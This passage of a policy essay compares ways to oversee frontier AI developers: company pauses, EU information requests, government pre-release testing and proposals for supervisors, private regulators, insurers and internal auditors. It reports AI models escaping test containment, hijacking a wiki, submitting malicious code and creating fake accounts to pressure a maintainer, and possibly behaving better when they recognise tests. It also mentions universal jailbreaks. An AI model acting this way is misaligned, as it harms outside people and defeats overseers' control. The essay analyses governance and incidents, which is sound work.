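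OpenAI stopped or slowed its work several times in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools.

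No statute ordered these pauses. They delayed valuable products while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. It is hard to explain why the company would accept the delays and the added cost if its safety process were only for show, as Krawiec's account of cosmetic compliance would suggest. OpenAI also disclosed its concerns about Astra quickly. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of ability.

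The September pause is especially encouraging because OpenAI apparently reacted to a limited breach before it became another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. The August pause came after an outside victim had gone public. OpenAI has since given staff 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In June, by contrast, responders could link suspicious activity to a test and leave it running.

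A voluntary pause also ends when the company wants it to. OpenAI has pledged to slow or stop whenever it can't sufficiently safeguard a system, but the company itself decides which safeguards are sufficient. The public documents don't show whether the Safety Advisory Group, the directors' committee or senior managers ordered each pause. The record is better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to stop than of the strength of its internal bodies.

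### Independent ratings

Outside ratings of the companies can differ widely depending on what they measure. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric and public information to check whether 16 companies had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. No company scored above 35 percent. A company that keeps modest promises can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

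The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on published evidence and survey answers. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses human abilities. The grades depend heavily on what the panel thinks a good company should do, but they allow comparisons between companies graded by the same panel.

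In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six whole systems of governance by rating them on qualities such as accountability and the ability to correct mistakes. Rost considers voluntary commitments by laboratories the weakest institutional design of the six. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that the sample can't separate the effect of weak institutions from that of more capable AI.

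All these raters work mainly from what companies choose to publish, and a review by the coalition Not For Private Gain shows how much that leaves out. The coalition checked 20 of the commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general and could mark only five as plainly met. It presumed compliance with another eight, largely because it had seen no sign of a breach. It considered three potentially broken, including the duty to put the mission first on safety, and marked the remaining four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The eight presumptions mostly favour OpenAI, although the coalition had campaigned over the restructuring and might be expected to mark harshly.

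### Employees' doubts

Employees can see much of what these raters can't. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that both companies had found those models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

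"Many" could mean twenty people or a thousand, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. The report suggests that information about danger is circulating inside the companies. It is less clear whether the people with the power to stop the work receive that information in a form that requires them to respond. Because SB 53 requires quarterly briefings on staff reports, directors should know more than reporters do about how widespread the doubts are.

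Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic objected that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and the attack on Hugging Face supports that view. At OpenAI, an internal-only model would also fall outside most of the framework that SB 53 makes binding.

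## The record of state access to AI developers

The employees who told Axios about their doubts had access to models that the public couldn't see. Government officials have had some of the same access since 2023, mostly because companies offered it. In 2026 the European Union and the United States also began to demand information that companies hadn't volunteered.

### The EU's year of dialogue

In the first year of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, the European Commission could not yet enforce them, and its AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues". Developers shared information and worked with officials on how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission calls the dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they aren't enough. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to begin with persuasion, as long as they notice when it has failed.

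During that year, officials could see a model only if its developer agreed. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. A Commission spokesperson quoted by KFGO said talks with Anthropic about Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, had not got that far. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Pisonero Hernández notes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Anthropic did offer ENISA access to Mythos.

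### Requests for information

Since August 2026, companies have had to answer the Commission's formal requests for information. The AI Office sent the first ones on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This date is probably the most reliable, because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents AI providers and saw the process first-hand. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) still presented them as news on September 9.

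The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) had described two ways for the office to begin. It could question every company that had signed the Code of Practice, which would expose gaps before they became accepted practice, or it could wait for a specific failure. The August requests were closer to the first approach, but they left out some developers. According to Nemko Digital, Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with those developers.

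Leaving some companies out saves work, but the Commission hasn't named the recipients, so outsiders can't tell which companies it excused. Officials may also be too confident about the companies they know best. In the study of medical device factories, inspection results stopped reliably predicting recalls when the same investigator kept returning.

In October the office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

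According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to account for every case in which a model breached its containment, state whether the breach affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about every breach is the most useful because the answer is much easier to prove wrong than a general description of a company's safeguards. If an employee or outside researcher later reveals a breach that a company left out, the office will know that the company's answer was incomplete.

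### What the Commission has and hasn't opened

As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company.

| Step | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogues | Since 2025 | Confirmed by the Commission |
| Requests to more than 30 companies | August 2026 | Confirmed by the Commission |
| Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | October 2026 | Confirmed by the Commission |
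| Formal proceedings against the two companies | December 2026 or January 2027 | Reported by Bloomberg from unnamed sources |
| Compulsory evaluation, market restriction or fine | None | None announced |

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. October headlines about an EU investigation were therefore correct only in the everyday sense of "investigation".

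Formal proceedings would start the process that can lead to a fine. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission can demand access to a model before it opens proceedings and, in an emergency, can also order a provider to keep a model off the market.

The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests that it may open cases quickly but be slow to impose penalties. The Digital Services Act's duties for those platforms applied from August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. Christoph says that none of the Commission's early cases led to a fine in the first year, but argues that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw it asking questions.

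The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's research exemption, because both companies' models were being tested when they broke out. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus about models still in testing. If courts reject the Commission's view, its inspectors will have little authority over the testing stage, when these incidents happened.

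### Incident reports that came late or not at all

Officials said in July that both companies had told the Commission about their hacking incidents before telling the public (Foo, 2026). But according to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

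OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts there. OpenAI did file a report on that incident, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson wouldn't say when. The date matters because the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

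Outside researchers found the wiki, and the companies disclosed the hacking. No public account credits the AI Office with discovering an incident. In an open letter described by Uuk, civil society groups and members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. The record so far supports their complaint, although the office has had its powers for only four months.

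### Government testing before release

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested AI models, but neither has had a legal right of access. Companies give them access, often before a release, and can ignore their advice.

The testing has led developers to fix flaws in their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the model could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that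 government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, and that it had restructured its safeguards in response.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) described universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but they were becoming harder to find. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find one in the earlier of two models released six months apart, and more than seven hours in the later one. The companies were also working on their safeguards without government help, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from AISI's testing.

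Both companies chose which of these results to publish. A company also wants to hear about a flaw it can fix in a day, since the fix costs little and protects its customers. Braithwaite expected voluntary programs to work well in such cases and badly when compliance is expensive. Neither company's 2025 account describes government testers persuading it to cancel a release or delay one for long.

### A British test that reached a real project

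In July 2026, AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

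When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the same model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of their improvement may come from recognising tests.

Testers have good reason to switch off a model's safeguards, because they want to know what a thief or a determined attacker could make it do. But this can make a government test more dangerous than ordinary use. If an inspectorate runs 200 such tests a year, and each has a 1 percent chance of affecting an outside system, it should expect two incidents a year on average, with an 87 percent chance of at least one.

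The institute investigated its own test, much as OpenAI and Anthropic investigated theirs. Anthropic also published an assessment, which provides some check on the official account. However, the reporting duties in SB 53 and the AI Act apply to developers, not to the governments that test their models.

### The June 2026 measures

In June 2026 the US president signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies can supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

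Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Developers still do not legally need permission to release a model, but a company that has watched officials take a competitor's best products off the market has a strong reason to show them its next model first and to wait if asked. If every large developer does this, the government can in effect veto releases.

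This informal veto still differs from a licence in important ways. A developer can release a model without applying, and the government might lose in court if it tried to stop every release this way. Two interventions are also a small sample for inferring a system. But a licensing law would normally give companies criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, which they lack under an informal veto. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

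Forced withdrawal is a far larger penalty than any fine under the state laws. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from the models it has to withdraw. Nineteen days without them would cost it about $520 million, or 520 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. But a penalty encourages care only if careless companies are more likely to suffer it than careful ones. Developers that don't know the criteria for forcing a withdrawal may invest in good relations with officials instead of better safeguards.

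### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has used a much older power to demand evidence. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

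Subpoenas can obtain evidence that the state AI laws don't require companies to disclose, including internal messages and managers' recollections. After the German wiki was discovered, Fortune (2026) reported that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that lawmakers should expand the existing laws so that the public learns about the next incident.

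The FTC examines unfair or deceptive practices, so it looks at whether a company misled or harmed consumers. A company that advertised a safeguard and then skipped it might have deceived its customers, but a deception case would be harder to bring against one that disclosed its model was dangerous or used a dangerous model only internally. Such inquiries also usually start after something has gone wrong. Anthropic has said that the probe could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models, but the FTC had not publicly accused either company of a violation when it confirmed the subpoenas.

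### Staff, pay and model access

The AI Office has more than 140 employees. Over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, and most of those have technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández. The unit is about the size of the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, with little more than one employee for each company that received a request in August. The campaign group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph cites this figure to argue that the office lacks the resources for its mandate.

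The office can also draw on the Scientific Panel. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most work in academia, so they can help the office ask better questions but can't replace full-time inspectors.

Britain has more testers but less power. AISI had over 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart started with up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2024. In 2025, AISI advertised technical jobs paying up to £145,000 (roughly $190,000), while Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs in the United States from about $315,000, not counting shares. A tester at the top of the British scale could therefore have earned at least 60 percent more by moving to one of those jobs. AISI still recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which gave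 it expertise but also close ties to the companies it tests.

On paper, the EU's inspectors can get more access to a model than almost any outside tester. The implementing act lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and inspectors can ask for at least as much access as the company's own employees have. Before the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contract the expert had with an AI provider in the previous twelve months. This reduces the risk of capture, but it may also reduce the already small number of available experts, because developers are the main customers for people who can test frontier models.

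### Protecting what inspectors hold

Every copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target. If a developer has a 2 percent chance of having a model's weights stolen in a year, giving copies to two governments with equally good security raises the chance of at least one theft to nearly 6 percent. The implementing act requires outside experts to follow suitable security procedures, which the Commission must assess before it appoints the experts. Members of the Scientific Panel sign confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission.

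Inspectors can avoid making a copy by testing the model on the developer's own computers. The developer might then watch the tests and learn how to pass them. To prevent this, the implementing act lets the Commission order a company to switch off logging that would trace the Commission's access. But those logs could help reconstruct a test that went wrong, like the British one in July. If the company has to switch off its logs, the inspectors need to keep a reliable record of their own.

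### Deference and arbitrary power

Secrecy protects trade secrets and unfixed security flaws, but it can also hide officials going easy on a company or punishing one for political reasons. There may have been good reasons for the Commission to excuse some developers from the August requests and for the Commerce Department to act against Anthropic's models. But without the names or the testing criteria, outsiders can't compare how officials treated different companies.

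European procedure gives companies more protection against arbitrary decisions. A company facing a fine can see much of the evidence in the Commission's file, and it can object to an outside evaluator who isn't independent. These rights take time to exercise, and companies can use them to delay. They also don't protect the public from officials who are too lenient, because if the Commission never opens a case, there are no findings to challenge.

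The US Commerce Department forced two models off the market within a month, and both were back by July 1. The European Commission has had the power to restrict models since August and hasn't used it. If Anthropic's models were dangerous in June, the American approach reduced the danger much faster than a European case probably would have. If they weren't, Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales. The administration has not released the framework that might help outsiders judge whether the models were dangerous.

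## Whether the evidence carries over, and which proposals fit it

European and American officials now oversee a handful of companies whose models change within weeks. Ethics committees, bank examiners and drug inspectors mostly worked under different conditions, so parts of their record may be a poor guide to AI.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared who does the checking in nine high-risk American industries and activities, from aircraft certification to the approval of radio devices. Government bodies did more of the work where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the evidence was sensitive and a company's claims were expensive to verify. They also did more where a few firms dominated the market. Frontier AI has most of these features. But the paper didn't measure whether the arrangements worked. It also classes aviation as an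 industry with heavy government involvement, although Boeing employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX.

### Seven conditions

Close inspection is affordable when there are few companies to inspect. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The same coverage of six AI developers would take 90 to 120 people. An AI inspectorate therefore need not visit as rarely as the FDA visits ethics boards. But having few firms also makes it hard to rotate inspectors, so the warning from repeat visits to medical device factories applies more strongly.

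**Rapid change.** Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. One reason to agree is that developers update their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version soon applies to a product nobody uses. When models change this fast, internal staff are better placed to detect problems because they can respond to an alert within minutes. A resident supervisor is also better placed than a visiting inspector. The finding that one workplace inspection reduced injuries for years carries over poorly, since it probably depended on repaired hazards staying repaired.

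**There is no agreed measure of compliance.** Drug developers know how to run a clinical trial, but Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that no comparable science exists for evaluating an AI system's risks or reliably reducing them. This makes the Gujarat reform harder to copy and means that a closer parallel is the ethics committees that reached unrelated verdicts on the same proposals.

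The former Federal Reserve governor Tarullo (2026) observes that Congress has never specified how safe supervision should make banks, so people can blame almost any bank failure at least partly on supervisors. A vague standard for AI favours neither self-governance nor state inspection, because a developer's internal committee can call nearly any safeguard adequate and an inspector can't easily prove otherwise. It helps to have several people test the same model, the kind of comparison that exposed problems in low-capital banks' risk estimates.

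Security against theft is a partial exception, because officials can test it by trying to break in. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes and includes such government tests in its strictest design for an AI security regime. The researchers rated that design highest for security and likely compliance, but also most burdensome for industry. They based these ratings on their judgement rather than measured results.

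Company staff are better paid than officials and know more about their models, which favours internal detection. These gaps also give more weight to the findings that FDA investigators' training and recent practice changed what they reported, and that patent examiners were generous to future employers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues against a central regulator but concedes that the British and American AI institutes have hired able people. Ball is more worried about funding. Congress has underfunded the bureau that enforces controls on AI chip exports, even though the controls often have support from both parties.

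**Secrecy.** Researchers can buy a car and take it apart, but not a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Hadfield adds that someone who tests a model through an interface can't easily tell whether the company has since changed it. This secrecy strengthens the case for inspectors with a legal right of access, and it makes Ranbaxy and TD Bank, which misled officials for years, more relevant to AI. Studies that judged inspectors by later recalls or bank failures are weaker evidence for AI, because outsiders may be unable to count failures that happen inside a laboratory.

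Ball instead concludes from secrecy that companies will share more with a neutral private body than with an agency that might punish them. The voluntary government tests offer only weak support, because they don't show that a developer would voluntarily disclose a reason to cancel a release.

**Strong competition.** An AI developer that delays a release may lose customers to a rival. So the German banks, which underreported risk more when they had more to gain, are probably a better guide to how AI developers would behave than Braithwaite's drug companies, where compliance staff often prevailed. Competition strengthens the case for outside enforcement that binds every company equally. But competition between countries can also make inspectors more lenient, if their government wants its own companies to win.

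A company may underinvest in preventing rare but very large harms because it can lose only what it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster, about the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States. The expected harm is $16 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the danger would be an excellent investment for society but would cost shareholders more than it saved them, so an internal officer who faithfully serves the shareholders would advise against it.

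This condition favours a checker that has a duty to the public and can block work before it starts. It makes the ethics committee's veto a more useful precedent, although those committees are supposed to ignore the long-range effects of research. Evidence that companies respond to fines matters less, because no fine can match the harm.

Speed and expertise are therefore reasons to have insiders find problems, while secrecy, competition and the size of the harm are reasons to have outsiders decide what to do about them. The main proposals differ on who those outsiders should be.

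### Government supervisors

Wills argues that supervision suits a technology whose worst risks are still speculative. Supervisors could start by spreading good safety practices among developers, and hold back strict rules until they had evidence of serious danger. They would also learn about abilities a company hadn't announced and models it used only internally. If a danger became clear, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

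Wills concedes that companies may not know how to comply when officials have so much discretion, and that officials could use it arbitrarily. In the longer article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills acknowledges that supervisors sometimes face little accountability but argues that they often act effectively. On pay, Wills answers that government can offer talented people real decision-making power.

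The access Wills proposes would fill the biggest gap in the American state laws, but the discretion given to supervisors is the weaker half of the proposal. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors correctly diagnosed its cash problem and used their discretion to wait. Safeguards against capture, such as rotating staff, don't force a hesitant supervisor to act.

### Licensed private regulators

Under Hadfield's "regulatory markets", a government sets the required outcome and licenses several private regulators to work out how to achieve it. For example, the government might require that a model not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Every developer has to hire one of these regulators and stay in good standing with it. Each regulator writes technical requirements and tests its clients against them.

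Competition among private regulators is supposed to attract money and talent to the unsolved problem of how to test AI. Hadfield developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which is one of the companies these regulators would oversee.

Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that passes a yearly audit by a licensed body gets protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The protection doesn't cover reckless behaviour by the developer, or damage by a model that escapes during internal use. Ball opposes a single government regulator mostly on political grounds, arguing that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and many others, and that a central agency would give them one place to lobby for restrictions.

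The obvious objection is that developers would shop for a lenient certifying body. Ball answers that if the government revokes a body's licence, every company it certified loses its legal protection, so careful companies have a reason to avoid bodies that certify careless ones. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, replies that this pressure is weak in a body with few members, which Ball's plan allows. Ball also intends revocation only for serious misconduct, so a body could be moderately lax for years.

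Hadfield answers that capture would be no more likely than at a public agency, and perhaps less likely, because a private regulator's market share falls to zero if the government finds that it has failed. Hadfield also says that the integrity of this regulatory model "rests entirely" on the government's capacity to regulate the private regulators.

It is doubtful that a government could judge private regulators by their results when harms are rare. A government can count accidents by self-driving cars and drop a private regulator whose clients crash too often. But a careful private regulator and a careless one could both go ten years without a catastrophe. Thomas argues that officials would have to run their own tests to tell them apart, which would duplicate the private regulators' work.

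Supporters also point to industries that already use independent checks. A commentary in Fortune (2026) backing the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers notes that Boeing wouldn't decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly. But Boeing's history shows that a formally independent check can still depend heavily on the company being checked. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, stress that the verifiers rather than the developers would design and run the tests. This would stop developers from setting themselves easy tests, but they could still choose their verifier. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the licensed-verifier model, and Ball was a fellow there.

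### Insurers with money at stake

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and non-resident fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, objects that competition among paid verifiers rewards leniency. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) compares the verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that competed to approve bad securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil adds that if the government had enough expertise to police the verifiers, there would be much less reason to use them.

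Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. The developer would choose and pay the insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would have to pay the claims. The insurer could raise the premium, demand repairs or reassess the company before a major training run. Weil cites Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent. It began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they had to cover fire losses.

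The incentive works only up to the policy's coverage limit. Suppose an insurer covers losses up to $10 billion. If a lapse raises the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 1 to 2 percent, expected claims rise by $100 million, and the insurer will care a great deal. If another lapse adds a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm also rises by $100 million, but expected claims rise by only $1 million.

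Weil admits that premiums won't reflect such extreme risks, and would keep some public oversight for them. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and answer for false ones. Developers could also share liability for a catastrophe that any one of them caused, and courts could award punitive damages after a near miss. Weil argues that many precautions, such as stronger containment, reduce both ordinary and catastrophic harm. This is plausible for the attack on Hugging Face, where better containment would have helped in either case. The argument is weaker for dangers that don't cause small losses first.

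Critics doubt that insurers could fill this role even for smaller risks. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. Cyber insurers took decades to improve their clients' security, and did so mainly through basic measures such as timely software updates. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers can't price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a loss history, and that they can charge more when a system is hard to evaluate.

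An insurer pays for a covered loss even if its assessment was careful, which resembles strict liability. A paper summarised on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) rejects strict liability for outside AI checkers and instead recommends rules on how they govern themselves and disclose their audits.

### An industry body under federal supervision

Thomas wants the companies to regulate one another, as American stockbrokers do. Brokers must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules, examines its members and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves the rules and can overrule FINRA's decisions. Thomas would give similar powers to the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, supervised by a new federal agency.

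Compulsory membership is the proposal's main advantage. Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause partly because rivals were racing ahead, and a rule that applied to everyone would weaken that excuse. The body could update minor testing rules immediately, though the agency could reverse the changes. The body could also suspend a model released in violation of the rules, and the agency could go to court if the body failed to act.

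FINRA, however, has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with a seat on the board alongside independent directors. A company that votes to suspend a rival's model might gain customers, but it would also set a precedent that the rival could later use against it. A dozen companies that meet regularly could easily come to tolerate one another's lapses. The reply is that a small industry is also easier for the public and the agency to watch. Thomas recognises that so few members would concentrate power and proposes strong independent directors and whistleblower protection, but does not require a majority of independent directors, which the Securities and Exchange Commission currently requires at FINRA.

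### Internal auditors

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team inside each company that reports to the board of directors rather than senior management. The auditors would attend meetings, interview staff and check whether the company follows its safety framework. They could also receive complaints from employees and challenge researchers who play down worrying results. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that such a team could continuously oversee company governance, models and the systems built around them.

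Directors need this information because they otherwise learn about safety mostly from the managers they oversee. Schuett acknowledges that managers can informally capture internal auditors, that the work may delay releases, and that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett therefore considers outside checks necessary as well. The cases of TD Bank and Silicon Valley Bank support that caution, since both had internal auditors. The proposal is inexpensive and companies could adopt it without a new law, but it gives the auditors no power to stop a model.

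| Proposal | Who appoints the checker | Who pays | Who repeats the checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wills: supervision | State | State, perhaps from fees on developers | Another official or agency, if the law requires it | Supervisor |
| Hadfield: regulatory markets | Developer, from licensed bodies | Mainly the developer | Government, when it reviews the private regulator | Government, by suspending a model's registration |
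| Ball: private governance | Developer, from licensed bodies | Private money | Government, when it reviews the private body | Developer, though it can lose legal protection |
| Weil: compulsory insurance | Developer picks the insurer, which can pick evaluators | Developer, through premiums | Insurer, while the policy runs | Insurer, in effect, by refusing cover |
| Thomas: industry body | Industry body | Developers, through fees | Federal agency | Industry body, or the agency through a court |
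| Schuett: internal audit | Company | Company | Outside auditors | Company |

The power to suspend a model comes from Hadfield's separate proposal for a national registry. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, so suspending a model's registration would quickly stop its lawful commercial use.

The Gujarat reform had a fixed share of tests repeated independently. None of the six proposals includes this, though it would be a simple and useful addition to any of them.

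### One weak safeguard under four designs

Suppose a developer's framework requires a filter to block at least 99 of 100 test requests for help with a biological weapon. Three weeks before release, an engineer runs the test and four requests get through. Fixing the filter would take six weeks and delay $300 million in sales.

If the filter blocks 96 percent of such requests, it has about a 9 percent chance of passing any one test of 100 requests by luck. If staff run ten fresh tests, the chance of at least one pass rises to 60 percent. Staff at a Ranbaxy factory got failed materials through by retesting them in the same way. The filter would almost certainly fail a test of 1,000 requests.

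**An internal committee** could hear about the failure the same day if the engineer reports every test, not just the one that passed. Its members may also know how to repair the filter. But if the committee only advises, the chief executive can release the model and promise to repair the filter later. The company could also lower the requirement to 95. California would require it to publish and justify that change within 30 days, but the model might be on sale by then. An internal auditor could tell the directors about the failed tests, and a directors' committee with a veto could hold the release.

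**A hired auditor** who comes once a year may arrive months after the release. If the auditor arrives in time, the company can present the passing test and argue, perhaps correctly, that the earlier tests used unrealistic requests. An auditor who insists on seeing all the tests risks losing the contract. If the auditor records the failure, the company still decides whether to release the model, unless the law requires a clean report. Even under the FRONTIER Act, the government might wait six months for a verifier's next report.

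**An assigned evaluator** writes 1,000 new requests, finds that about 40 get through and reports the result to the state. The company can't replace the evaluator, and a second evaluator repeats part of the test. But the agency may still act too late. If officials take six weeks to respond, the model will already have been on sale for three weeks. The state therefore needs a rule that blocks the release until officials respond, and a deadline for their response so that they can't delay the company indefinitely.

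**A resident state supervisor** can see the failed test in the company's records without waiting for a report, and can ask the engineer why there were ten more. The powers Wills proposes would let the supervisor delay the release that afternoon. The company might instead offer a temporary measure, such as having staff review suspicious conversations, and the supervisor might reasonably accept. If that happens before every release, the exception becomes the standard. A sensible limit would require a senior official to sign and publish each exception, and someone from outside the resident team to run the next test.
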